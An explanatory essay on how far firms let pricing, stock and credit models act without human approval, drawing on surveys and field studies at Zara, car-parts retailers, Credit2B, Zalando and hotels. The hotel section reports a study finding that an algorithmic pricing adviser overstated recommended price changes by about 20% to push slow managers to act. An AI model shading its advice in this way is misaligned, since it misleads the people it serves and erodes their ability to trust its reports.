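# Human Oversight and the Limits of Automated Decisions in AI-Driven Management Accounting

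## Management accounting decisions and the ways a model can take part in them

Management accounting provides the people who run an organisation with product costs, budgets, sales forecasts and comparisons of planned and actual results. They use these figures to set prices, control costs and allocate capital. OpenStax's textbook chapter *1.2 Distinguish between Financial and Managerial Accounting* also calls this work managerial accounting and cost accounting.

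Financial reporting serves outsiders such as investors, lenders and tax authorities. It follows fixed rules (in the United States, generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP), describes the company as a whole, and covers past periods. Annual statements appear several weeks after the year ends, and an independent accountant must audit them if the company is listed on a stock exchange. Management accounting has none of these constraints, so a firm can design its internal reports as it likes, break the figures down to one product or one employee, report hours worked as well as dollars spent, and ask for a new estimate whenever a decision comes up. Managers who want figures quickly have to accept less exact ones, as OpenStax points out.

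No outside auditor routinely examines an internal sales forecast or price calculation, except where it feeds into the published accounts. If a model produces these figures, a firm that wants the model checked has to arrange that itself.

### Stock, prices and capital

An invented furniture retailer can illustrate the three kinds of decision that matter here.

Cost and stock decisions determine how much to buy or make, how much to hold, and what an activity should cost. Suppose the retailer must order garden chairs once, before the summer. Each chair costs $40 and sells for $70, and any left over in September sell for $25. Each leftover chair therefore loses $15, while each missed sale loses the $30 profit it would have earned. The forecast gives a 30% chance that customers will want 80 chairs, a 40% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 120. If the retailer orders 100, the expected cost of having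 too many or too few is $270, made up of $90 from a 30% chance of 20 leftover chairs and $180 from a 30% chance of 20 missed sales. The expected cost is $300 for an order of 120 and $600 for an order of 80. The smallest order is the most costly, despite looking cautious, because a missed sale loses twice as much as a leftover chair.

Managers usually judge a price by its contribution margin, which is the price minus the variable cost, or the cost that each extra unit adds. Rent and salaries are left out because one more sale does not change them. A retailer sells 100 desk lamps a week at $70, and each lamp has a variable cost of $40, so a lamp contributes $30 and the weekly total is $3,000. A model proposes cutting the price to $64. This is a cut of less than 9%, but it reduces the contribution to $24 a lamp, so the retailer would have to sell 125 lamps, or 25% more, to earn the same $3,000.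 The model forecasts sales of 135 lamps, which would raise the weekly contribution by $240 to $3,240. The manager, who knows that a competitor is about to open across the road, expects sales of 115, which would lower it by $240 to $2,760.

Capital allocation divides a firm's money among uses that last for years, such as machines, shops or whole businesses. Lumen Learning's *Financial vs Managerial Accounting* counts choices about when to borrow or invest among the purposes of management accounting. The standard test is net present value (NPV), which discounts future cash because a dollar in three years is worth less than a dollar now:

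NPV = −I + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here I is the sum paid at the start, C₁ to Cₙ are the net cash receipts of years 1 to n, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that the firm could earn elsewhere at similar risk. A positive NPV favours the investment. Suppose the retailer can buy a packing machine for $100,000 that saves $40,000 a year for three years. The savings add up to $120,000, but at a discount rate of 10% they are worth only $99,474 today, which makes the NPV −$526. If the forecast saving is 5% higher, at $42,000 a year, the NPV becomes +$4,448 and the answer is reversed.

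The arithmetic in all three examples is simple. The hard part is forecasting demand, customers' response to a price or future cash, and a model can supply that forecast. The decisions differ in how quickly a bad forecast shows and how hard they are to reverse. The retailer can put the lamp's price back to $70 next Monday, but it will have the chairs until September and the machine for three years. For those two decisions, a check beforehand is worth more than a check afterwards.

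### From a recommendation to full delegation

The word "model" can mean a statistical formula fitted to past sales, a machine-learning system or a large language model. An AI agent goes beyond a single forecast by planning and carrying out several steps, using other software, with little human input. Much of the field evidence on pricing and stock comes from the older statistical tools, so the date of each result matters.

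At the lowest degree of automation, the $64 for the lamp is a recommendation, a proposal that a person may accept or reject. Requiring a manager to accept each price before it reaches the shop is called approval. The manager may accept the $64, keep the $70 or choose $67. Either of the last two is an override, a decision to replace or change what the model recommended. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people follow unchanged.

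Approving 4,000 new prices a week at two minutes each would take 133 hours, the work of more than three full-time employees. The retailer might therefore let price changes of up to 5% take effect immediately and send only larger ones to a manager. This is called exception review, in which people check only the cases that the system flags. The lamp's price cut of almost 9% would still go to the manager. If the system flags 3% of prices, checking them would take four hours a week instead of 133.

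The remaining 97% of prices are delegated, meaning that the model's decision takes effect without anyone approving it first. Under full delegation, the model sets every price this way. A person may still monitor the system by watching weekly sales and margins and adjusting it, for instance by forbidding any price that leaves a contribution below $20, but nobody reviews the prices of individual lamps.

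Each arrangement lets different mistakes through. Suppose the lamp's supplier has raised its charge, so the variable cost is now $60, but the model still uses $40 and proposes a price of $67. A manager who approves every price might remember the supplier's letter, or might accept the price without checking it after approving hundreds of others that day. Exception review misses the error because the $3 cut is under the 5% limit and the rule doesn't include costs. Monitoring finds it after a week or two, when the margin report shows lamps contributing $7 each, and that delay is tolerable for lamps.

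### Two ways of misjudging a model, and the duty to answer for it

Managers can rely on a model too little or too much. Algorithm aversion means giving a model's advice less weight than equally good or worse human advice. For example, a manager rejects the model's $64 but would have accepted it from a colleague with the same track record. Automation bias means accepting a model's output without enough scrutiny, including when the output is wrong, as when the manager has read the supplier's letter and approves the $67 anyway. Neither can be identified from the override rate alone. A manager who overrides because of the competitor across the road may have information that the model lacks, and a low override rate may reflect a good model or an inattentive manager.

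The term "algorithm aversion" goes back to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm err became less likely to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster. Four years later, in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency among lay people, who gave identical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

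Accountability is the duty of a person or firm to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Under approval, the accountable person is easy to identify, at least on paper, because somebody accepted the price of the lamp. Under exception review, accountability falls on whoever chose the 5% limit. Under full delegation, it falls on whoever switched the system on, or perhaps on the company that sold it. The further a firm moves towards delegation, the more it needs to decide in advance who is accountable.

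### How far finance departments had gone by late 2026

Most large finance departments now use AI in some form, according to surveys by three firms that advise finance chiefs: Gartner (2025), KPMG (*Global AI in Finance 2026*, 2026) and Protiviti (*2026 Global Finance Trends Survey Report*, 2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Finance functions using AI | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
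| Gartner | 183 chief financial officers (CFOs) and senior finance leaders | May–June 2025 | 59% | 58% in 2024, 37% in 2023 |
| KPMG | 1,013 senior finance leaders, at firms with revenue of at least $250 million | March 2026 | 75% | 30% in 2024 |
| Protiviti | 902 finance leaders and managers | April–June 2026 | 77% | 72% in 2025 |

The reported levels of AI use are somewhat doubtful. The 2024 figure is 58% in one survey and 30% in another, so the results depend heavily on what counts as use and who answers. KPMG acknowledges that technology and financial companies are over-represented in its sample and that its questions changed between the two waves. Official statistics that include small firms show much lower use. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, 4.7% of Irish enterprises used AI for accounting or financial management in 2025.

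Finance teams also use AI much less for decisions than for the forecasts behind them. Among the AI users in Protiviti's sample, 76% apply it to financial forecasting, 15% to pricing strategy and 12% to portfolio optimisation. The last two figures were both 33% a year earlier, and a change in who answered may explain part of such a steep fall. Pricing systems also often belong to sales or merchandising departments, in which case a survey of finance staff would miss them. Gartner (2026) surveyed 204 finance leaders in March and found that 45% of AI investments in finance lean towards productivity and 20% towards the quality of decisions. Finance chiefs hold back most on capital. In a survey of 1,500 CFOs by IBM (2026), which sells AI systems, only 6% let AI recommend moving capital or move it within set limits.

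People who use AI output spend a good deal of time checking it. The software vendor Datarails surveyed 270 finance leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees in July 2026. Of these, 96% spend at least a tenth of their workday verifying or correcting AI output, and 56% said team members had received materially different answers from the same prompt and data, according to The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List*. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* reports that only 5% would send an AI-produced financial report to the board without human review. Datarails sells planning software to finance teams, so it has an interest in these numbers, but the reluctance to rely on unreviewed AI output fits what the other surveys found about capital.

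The figures for whole organisations are lower. *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks* (Beasley, Branson and Pagach, 2026) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 1,735 executives for North Carolina State University and AICPA-CIMA, an alliance of two professional bodies for accountants. CFOs made up 20% of the sample and controllers, who run a firm's accounting, another 15%. Overall, 26% said generative AI was affecting their business model "mostly" or "extensively", ranging from 19% in North America to 37% in South Africa. Similar shares reported having enough of the necessary skills (24%), suitable IT systems (25%) and sufficient preparation for new regulation (27%). A third of the respondents came from organisations with revenue below $10 million, which helps to explain the gap between these figures and those in the table.

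The most detailed numbers on delegation come from Avalara's *Agents of Change*, for which Censuswide surveyed more than 1,500 CFOs and senior finance leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Australia in June 2026. Avalara sells AI agents for tax compliance, and every respondent's organisation had deployed, piloted or evaluated agents in finance during the previous year. The survey therefore shows how firms that use or are considering agents arrange the work, not how common agents are. According to FM magazine's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?*, the most common arrangement in all seven processes was that agents recommend and humans must approve. Exception review reached 19% in financial planning and analysis, the process closest to management accounting, and between 10% and 14% in the other six, which included invoicing, procurement and tax.

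The same respondents were much less settled on who would be accountable if an agent made a significant error. Nearly a quarter (23%) said responsibility would be unclear or would rest with no one. Another 22% named the vendor, where the contract says so, 20% the individual who deploys or manages the agent, 19% the team that does so, and 16% the executive who approved the investment. Three in ten had not updated their internal control framework in the past year to allow for agents. This framework is the set of procedures that keep a firm's operations, reports and legal compliance reliable. Yet 53% were very confident that they could explain an agent's actions to an auditor. Avalara also found that only 28% require a vendor's agent to keep documented logs of how it reaches its decisions before they let it operate, which is hard to reconcile with that confidence.

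These questionnaires record what finance leaders believe about their own arrangements. Field studies and experiments that compare recommendations, overrides and results can test whether the manager with the competitor across the road does better than the model. Lawsuits and a business failure show what happens when a recommendation is bad. These cases raise the questions of where human judgement improves or worsens a decision, who is accountable when a model's recommendation goes wrong, and how far managers trust such recommendations.

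## When staff may overrule a model: retail markdowns, stock levels and trade credit

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, holds a clearance sale at the end of each summer and winter season. In 2008 it adopted a system that recommends how far to cut each price. Staff were free to overrule the system, and did so far more often than the company expected. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used Zara's records to find out when and why staff overruled it.

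### Clearance prices at Zara

A sale lasts 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country, helped by a small committee, sets the markdowns, usually once a week. Managers price whole categories of clothing, such as all the women's basic tops that now cost €14.95. Prices can only fall during a sale, and once two categories reach the same price, they must share a price until the sale ends, which leaves the manager with fewer prices to set.

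Each week, the system uses the latest figures to forecast demand and search for the prices that would bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale. Because Zara has already bought the clothes, maximising revenue comes close to maximising contribution. The best prices may well leave some clothes unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 jumpers and could sell 60 of them at €20 or all 100 at €10. The higher price leaves 40 jumpers unsold but brings in €1,200, compared with €1,000 at the lower price.

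Managers were used to thinking differently. Their old weekly reports showed how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale. If the stock would outlast the sale, they usually marked it down. They also cut prices to merge categories, and they generally hoped to sell at least 90% of the initial stock. Under that rule, they would mark the jumpers down to €10.

A pilot in two countries in 2008 raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and Zara extended the system country by country until 2012. Zara left the final decision with the country managers. Where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the system but could override any price, while managers at franchise companies could ignore it. Managers' incentive pay rose with the revenue they generated, so Zara assumed they would follow the recommendations voluntarily.

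The records cover seven sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013, with 374,366 observations from 20 groups of women's clothing. The number of countries grew from 56 to 84. The main analysis uses the winter 2010 sale, before Zara changed what the system displayed.

| Winter 2010 sale | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 34 | 22 |
| Adherence | 61.0% | 46.4% |
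| Manager set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Manager set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The system often recommended no change and the manager cut the price anyway. The median markdown was zero in the system's recommendations and 19.9% in the managers' decisions.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca separate an override into two decisions, whether to depart from the recommended price and by how much. When a manager follows the recommendation, the data do not show what price he or she would have chosen alone. Some of these managers had the same price in mind, and others changed their minds. An analysis of the overrides alone would leave out both groups and give a distorted picture of them. A two-step method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979 corrects for this. The first step estimates the probability of an override for each pricing decision. The second estimates the size of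 the override, |P − R| / R, where P is the manager's price and R the recommended one, and adds a correction term calculated from the first step. Ideally, some factor would influence whether managers override but not by how much. The Zara study has no such factor and relies on the mathematical shape of the correction term, which is a weaker basis, although the researchers also checked the results with other statistical models.

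Managers overrode the recommended price more often when the stock would last longer. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week of stock was associated with a 0.91-percentage-point rise in the probability of an override, which averaged 39.0%, and a 1.25-point rise in the departure from the recommended price, which averaged 11.6%. The franchise figures were similar. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to salience, the tendency to give most weight to whatever is most visible. Managers could see the unsold clothes, and stock figures still dominated the screen, whereas revenue over the rest of the sale was only a forecast.

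A heavier workload had opposite effects in the two kinds of country. Each additional category in a product group raised the probability of an override by 2.64 points where Zara owned the stores and lowered it by 1.5 points in franchise countries, though the second result is statistically weaker. The managers of Zara's own stores all worked at headquarters in Spain, where colleagues could compare them, and may have felt more need to prove their worth when the task was harder. Franchise managers did not face that comparison and may have been happier to follow the system's recommendations. When managers of either kind did override the system, they typically ended up with one category fewer than it recommended, as they had under the old rule.

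In summer 2011 Zara began showing managers the measure that the system was maximising, clearance revenue as a share of the initial stock's full-price value. Adherence in franchise countries did not noticeably change. Managers could not tell from the score alone whether it was good. In summer 2012 Zara added the manager's own score for the same product group and week of the previous year, and franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to countries with Zara's own stores. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had previously adhered least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had adhered most. Some of this convergence would probably have happened anyway, because unusually high or low figures tend to move back towards the average.

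Both changes reached every country at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The managers of Zara's own stores had also helped to design the new screen and may have responded to it, in which case 9.5 points is an underestimate. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call these results preliminary. Adherence still averaged less than 70% after the changes.

The study explains the overrides better than it measures their cost. Revenue scores were higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but much else can change in three years, and the evidence that the recommended prices were better comes mainly from the two-country pilot. It is also impossible to tell from these records whether a manager knew something useful about local demand or just wanted an empty stockroom. To find out, a firm has to let some overrides take effect and block others at random.

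### Stocking decisions at car-parts shops

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a field experiment at an American retailer of replacement car parts. Choosing stock is hard in this trade because a car model has around 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a driver whose car has broken down will not wait for a shop to order one. The retailer's algorithm forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and it flagged slow sellers for removal. The merchants, who choose what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these removals, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

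For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, across more than 30,000 products. Because the selection was random, the difference in profit between the two sets of stores measures the overrides' effect. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

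A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but a merchant can ask suppliers about it. Owners take cars under warranty to dealers, who buy their parts from manufacturers such as Bosch. Those manufacturers therefore learn which parts fail well before the cars' owners start going to independent shops. Merchants told the researchers that they talked to suppliers about this all the time. After a part has been on the market for several years, its own sales record contains most of what a supplier could add.

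The accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole studied individual decisions at a car-parts retailer in work sponsored by the accountants' body CIMA. Their FM magazine article, *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, reports that managers overrode 48% of the model's stocking recommendations in one product category. Managers made the right choice in 53% of all decisions. In another 38% they overrode the model when they probably should not have, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved. By these figures, roughly four out of five overrides were probably mistakes.

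The researchers also found that managers' judgement helped with new products and with parts whose demand was volatile, but managers were only slightly more likely to intervene in those cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and less than 6% higher for parts with volatile demand. Managers used their discretion almost everywhere, including where they had little to add.

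Some managers also gave in to pressure from independent store owners, whom the retailer supplied along with its own shops. These owners were careful with cash and tended to see the model as a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model about as often for both kinds of store, but they reduced the stock in 37% of their overrides for independents, compared with 7% for company stores, and so left out parts that would probably have sold.

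*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in the same trade, with a better result. Merchants at a chain of spare-parts shops could change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to decide the stock. This raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

Nearly all the profit gain came from a small share of the products. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues rank 17,476 products by gross margin earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the gain and the top fifth for 97%. The merchants' changes reduced profit on some low-margin products. Yet the 24 merchants adjusted about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low. The chain could apparently have kept nearly all the benefit by using gross margin to flag exceptions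 and asking the merchants to review only the top fifth of products.

Discretion may have lost money in the first experiment and made money in the second because people stepped in at different stages of the decision. A merchant who vetoes a removal has to judge both how many parts will sell and whether those sales justify the shelf space. A merchant who corrects the forecast judges only how many will sell, which is where talking to a supplier helps, and leaves the decision about shelf space to the algorithm. However, no experiment has isolated the effect of the stage at which people step in, and the two trials also differed in their products and in the decisions the algorithm made.

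### Credit lines for business customers

Suppliers often give trade credit, which means they deliver goods now and let the customer pay later, usually without interest. They have to decide how much each customer may owe. Costello, Down and Mehta studied this decision in *Machine + Man* (2019; published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in 2020), using an experiment with 428 suppliers and close to 500,000 customers. All the suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company that pools their payment records. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late or on time, and Credit2B turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line.

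At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers saw a slider set to the recommended credit line. They could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommended figure. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model. Before the trial, the average loan in both groups was already about 51% above or below the recommended line. But many firms required a Credit2B report in the file before they would approve a loan, and some tightly restricted departures from it. Moving the slider changed the report itself, so credit managers could use their own judgement and still follow the approval procedure. Departures from the model then grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among the rest. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than people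 with a machine.

The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. They did not lend more in total, but they shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, late payment in their portfolios fell by 13% more over the next two months than in the other group's, and their debts became less likely to go to a collection agency. This suggests the suppliers knew their customers well enough to pick out reliable payers among those with poor scores.

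This advantage appeared only among very obscure customers, meaning private firms with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. The extra discretion made no measurable difference to payment by listed companies or by private firms with such an account.

Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, the extra discretion made payment worse. But total orders rose 68% more among suppliers with the slider. The order figures are totals for each supplier, so we can't tell from them whether the new business came from those contested customers. Taking on more risk to win sales can make sense, though. If a supplier ships goods for $10,000 that cost it $7,000 to make, it gains a contribution of $3,000 if the customer pays and loses $7,000 if the customer never does. The sale is worth making as long as the risk of non-payment is below 30%. A model that predicts only late payment leaves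 out the $3,000 gain. Costello and colleagues suggest that the credit managers were weighing future sales against risk. But staff whose bonuses depended on sales would have behaved the same way, and the researchers could not see how the suppliers paid them.

Two months is a short time to judge a credit policy, and a 68% difference in orders over that time is surprisingly large. Credit2B did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers had to infer its use from the loans. They did not register in advance the customer groups they compared, although theory guided their choice. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

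### What a manager has to know for an override to pay

The best argument for letting staff overrule a good model is that they may have private information, relevant facts that the model lacks. The car-parts merchants had it from suppliers, and the credit managers had it from dealing with their customers. But even a well-informed person can make a forecast worse, because every adjustment also introduces that person's own errors. Kesavan and colleagues work out how good the information has to be. Let ε be the model's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the manager's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is:

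Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

The last term is negative if the manager tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustment reduces the variance only if Cov(ε, η) < −½ Var(η). If the standard deviation of the manager's adjustments is half that of the model's errors, the correlation between the two must be below −0.25, and if the standard deviations are equal, it must be below −0.5. A manager who makes larger adjustments therefore has to be better at spotting the model's errors.

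The merchants in the 2025 experiment passed this test comfortably. Their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 through the last term, a net reduction of about 1,768. The average adjustment was only 0.32, so they were not simply correcting a forecast that was always too high or too low.

Many forecasters do less well. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, particularly large ones. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes an analysis of 30 million forecasts at a major European grocery retailer, where planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, partly because of optimism.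 Planners who raise a forecast may be hoping for higher sales without having any new information.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied an online small-business lender whose loan officers decide on applications after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they drew on more soft information, which is hard to put into a database, and less where their own interests conflicted with the lender's. According to a discussant's slides, *AI-assisted Lending* (2026), the soft information in the officers' written comments included business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash flow.

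Information that only staff hold can later become available to a model. In the trade-credit experiment, staff had no measurable advantage over the model in judging private firms that used social media, perhaps because the model already had enough data on them. A language model could also read loan officers' comments or a supplier's emails, which would narrow the human advantage further. The systems at Zara, the car-parts retailers and Credit2B were older forecasting and optimisation tools, so their results do not show how much advantage staff would keep over a language model.

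Automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to people may not improve decisions, because a case that is hard for a model can be hard for a person too. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on the risky and complicated ones. In *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, a study of about 1,888 retail products, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) found that people improved machine-learning forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty low. They were least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. In the CIMA-sponsored study, by contrast, managers did help with volatile car parts, possibly because they had a source of news about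 those parts. Without such a source, a person can also only guess when a forecast is uncertain.

Habits and incentives explain much of the rest. The Zara managers earned more when revenue rose, so their pay gave them no reason to clear the shelves, and an old habit is the likelier cause. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports similar behaviour in ordering, where store managers delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. Incentives clearly mattered to the independent car-parts dealers. In the car-loan experiment, too, the algorithm's lead was larger at the thresholds where underwriters' interests were most likely to differ from the lender's.

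The two problems need different remedies. Zara made progress against a habit by giving managers a figure they could interpret, but a better screen would do little to help a shop owner who is short of cash. The FM magazine article suggests selling to such owners on consignment, so that the shop pays for a part only after a customer buys it.

This evidence does not establish algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because nobody offered the Zara managers the same prices from a colleague, a comparison that laboratory experiments can make. Managers can also influence the recommendations they receive. In hotels, their slowness to change prices can distort the advice.

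### Deciding which overrides to accept

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, found that it could partly tell in advance which price overrides would make money and which would lose it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments there. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, and the price takes effect unless a category manager overrides it. Overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

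Zalando's category managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm's data may miss. But they choose a single discount for all countries, and they can only lower a price. Before an override takes effect, Zalando can compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. The first experiment, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, used this comparison to identify the worse half of the overrides and blocked a random selection from that half for 15 days. Where Zalando blocked the overrides, prices were 30% higher, sales 65% lower and profit 237% higher.

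The second experiment blocked overrides regardless of their score, for 13 days, across about 650,000 products in eight countries. Among products for which managers had proposed a discount, on average, sales fell by 39% and profit did not change significantly. Blocking overrides with above-median scores reduced profit. Blocking those with below-median scores appeared to raise it, but this time the increase was not statistically significant.

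Two weeks is a short time in fashion, and clothes that stay on the shelf at a higher price may need a deeper discount later, which would reduce the 237%. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando. The score has a more basic problem because it comes from the company's own forecasts. If a manager cuts a price because of a trend that the forecast missed, the override may score poorly for the same reason it is valuable. On average, the score still separated good overrides from bad ones, so a company could sensibly use it for exception review, sending low-scoring overrides to a second person and letting the others through.

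Another option is to divide the work by type of case. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, studied prices that salespeople quote to business customers. They built a model that imitates a salesperson's own pricing without the day-to-day inconsistency. In a field experiment and simulations, combining the model with the salesperson's judgement led to higher profits than either alone. The salesperson interpreted circumstances that were hard to code as data.

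Telling staff to follow the model more often would be a mistake in some firms. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. Those officers needed help resisting automation bias, whereas Zara wanted its managers to override less. A firm must measure how much money its overrides make or lose to find out which problem it has.

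Management accountants are well suited to this job. AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* argues that their central role in planning allows them to find and correct weaknesses in control systems. For each override, they would need to record the model's figure, the manager's figure, the manager's reason and the eventual profit. They would also need to leave a small random share of overrides unapplied, as the car-parts retailer did, to learn what the model's choices would have earned. This costs little for a lamp or a brake pad, but a firm makes too few decisions about factories or takeovers to experiment with them, so it has to examine the manager's reasons before it spends the money.

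## Hotel pricing: how keeping a manager in charge changes the advice

An outside adviser may have a reason to recommend a price other than the one its model calculates to be best, though studies of overrides usually assume the two are the same. If managers are slow to change prices, overstating the change needed may get them to act sooner. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for such overstatement in hotel pricing and estimated that the recommended price changes were about 20% too large. *Management Science* published the study in January 2026.

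### Nine hotels and their adviser

The adviser is a European company that sells price recommendations to hundreds of independent hotels. Its algorithm uses bookings, weather, local events, public holidays, each hotel's reputation and competitors' prices. The data cover nine of its client hotels, eight in resorts and one in a city, for about 14 months. An early draft, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Decisions* (2021), had about 5.5 million prices, and the final version has almost 6 million. Since the draft dates from 2021, the system predates current language models.

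Most of these hotels are family businesses with about 50 rooms, and pricing takes up a small part of the manager's week. But each room type has a separate price for every future date, so a typical hotel has roughly 2,000 prices to manage. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* attributes managers' difficulty in keeping up to the volume of recommendations. A manager can accept recommendations with one click but has to open another screen to enter a different price. If the manager does nothing, the old price stays.

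Managers left prices unchanged far more often than they changed them. The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once a week, while managers changed the price about once every 35 days. Even when the recommendation had moved by at least 10%, the chance that a manager would change the price on a given day averaged only 14% across the hotels.

When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. A firm that measured adherence only when prices changed would conclude that its managers trusted the algorithm, and would miss the days when they ignored it.

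These copying rates come from about 2 million observations in which the price had initially matched the recommendation. In the same sample, managers who typed in their own price changed it by an average of only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation, as if they expected the recommended changes to be too large.

### Why exaggeration can pay

The adviser charges a fixed fee, but it uses its clients' revenue growth in its advertising, so it gains when a hotel does well. However, only the manager has to spend time changing prices, so the adviser would like more frequent changes than the manager finds worthwhile.

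Suppose a room is priced at €100, but the best price according to the algorithm's data is €110. Suppose also that a wrong price costs the hotel €0.10 times the square of the difference, in euros, from the best price. Leaving the price at €100 then costs the hotel €10. A manager who believes an honest recommendation of €110 will accept it if avoiding the effort of doing so is worth less than €10 to them. On a busy day, when avoiding that effort is worth €12, the manager will leave the price at €100.

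If the adviser recommends €112 instead, a trusting manager thinks that doing nothing would cost €14.40, and accepts the recommendation even on the busy day. The hotel now charges €2 too much, which costs it €0.40 instead of €10. This is a better result by the adviser's measure, but the manager has spent €12 worth of effort to gain €9.60.

Managers who deal with the same adviser for months will probably notice the exaggeration. Once they expect every change to be overstated by a fifth, they read a proposed €12 rise as a €10 one. The exaggeration then stops working, but the adviser can't drop it, because managers would discount an honest recommendation too.

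| Recommendation | Best price, as the manager understands it | Gain the manager expects from accepting |
|---|---|---|
| €110, taken at face value | €110 | €10.00 |
| €112, taken at face value | €112 | €14.40 |
| €112, discounted | €110 | €9.60 |
| €110, discounted | €108.33 | €6.67 |

The adviser and the managers would both do best if the advice were honest and managers believed it. Instead, they end up in the third row, where managers act slightly less often than they would on trusted advice and copy a price that is €2 too high. The adviser limits its exaggeration because managers copy most recommendations, so exaggerating more would make each copied price more wrong.

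### The model and the manager's own knowledge

The example leaves out what the manager knows. Garcia and colleagues include it by splitting the best price into three parts, all measured as percentage changes since the last time the manager set the price:

p* = x + y + z

r = x / λ

Loss = η(p − p*)²

Here p* is the best price and p is the price the hotel charges. The algorithm has information x. The manager has information y, which comes to mind as soon as he or she thinks about the room, and can find out z with further work. The recommendation is r, and η sets how costly a wrong price is. The advice is honest when λ is 1 and becomes more exaggerated the further λ falls below 1.

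The manager sees the current price and the recommendation r without effort, and can leave the price alone. Thinking about the room takes some effort and brings y to mind. The manager can then copy r, or make a further effort to learn z and set any price. A manager who learns z will choose λr + y + z, which corrects for the exaggeration in r and adds what the manager knows.

Suppose x is 10% and λ is 0.83, so the adviser recommends a rise of 12%. The manager knows that the hotel's chef will be on leave that week, which lowers the best price by 6%. The right increase is 4%, so the manager has a good reason to type in a price instead of copying the recommendation, which would overshoot by 8 percentage points. Another manager, who knows of a nearby wedding that raises the best price by 2%, can copy the 12% and be right.

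The prices that managers type in therefore come disproportionately from cases where their own information contradicts the recommendation. Once these cases are allowed for, the adviser overstates changes by an estimated factor of 1.2. The 0.72% response alone would imply a factor of 1/0.72, or 1.39, but part of that weak response comes from managers such as the one with the absent chef.

### How the researchers estimated the exaggeration

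Garcia and colleagues estimated the model's unknown quantities by simulating it with different values until it reproduced seven features of the data, including how widely prices varied, how often managers changed them and how often they copied the recommendation. They also required that the adviser could not gain by secretly exaggerating a little more or less. They had no access to the algorithm and ran no experiment. The pooled estimate of λ is 0.83. Estimates for individual hotels range from 0.93 at the city hotel, where the adviser overstates price changes by about 8%, to 0.60 at one of the resorts, where it overstates them by about 67%.

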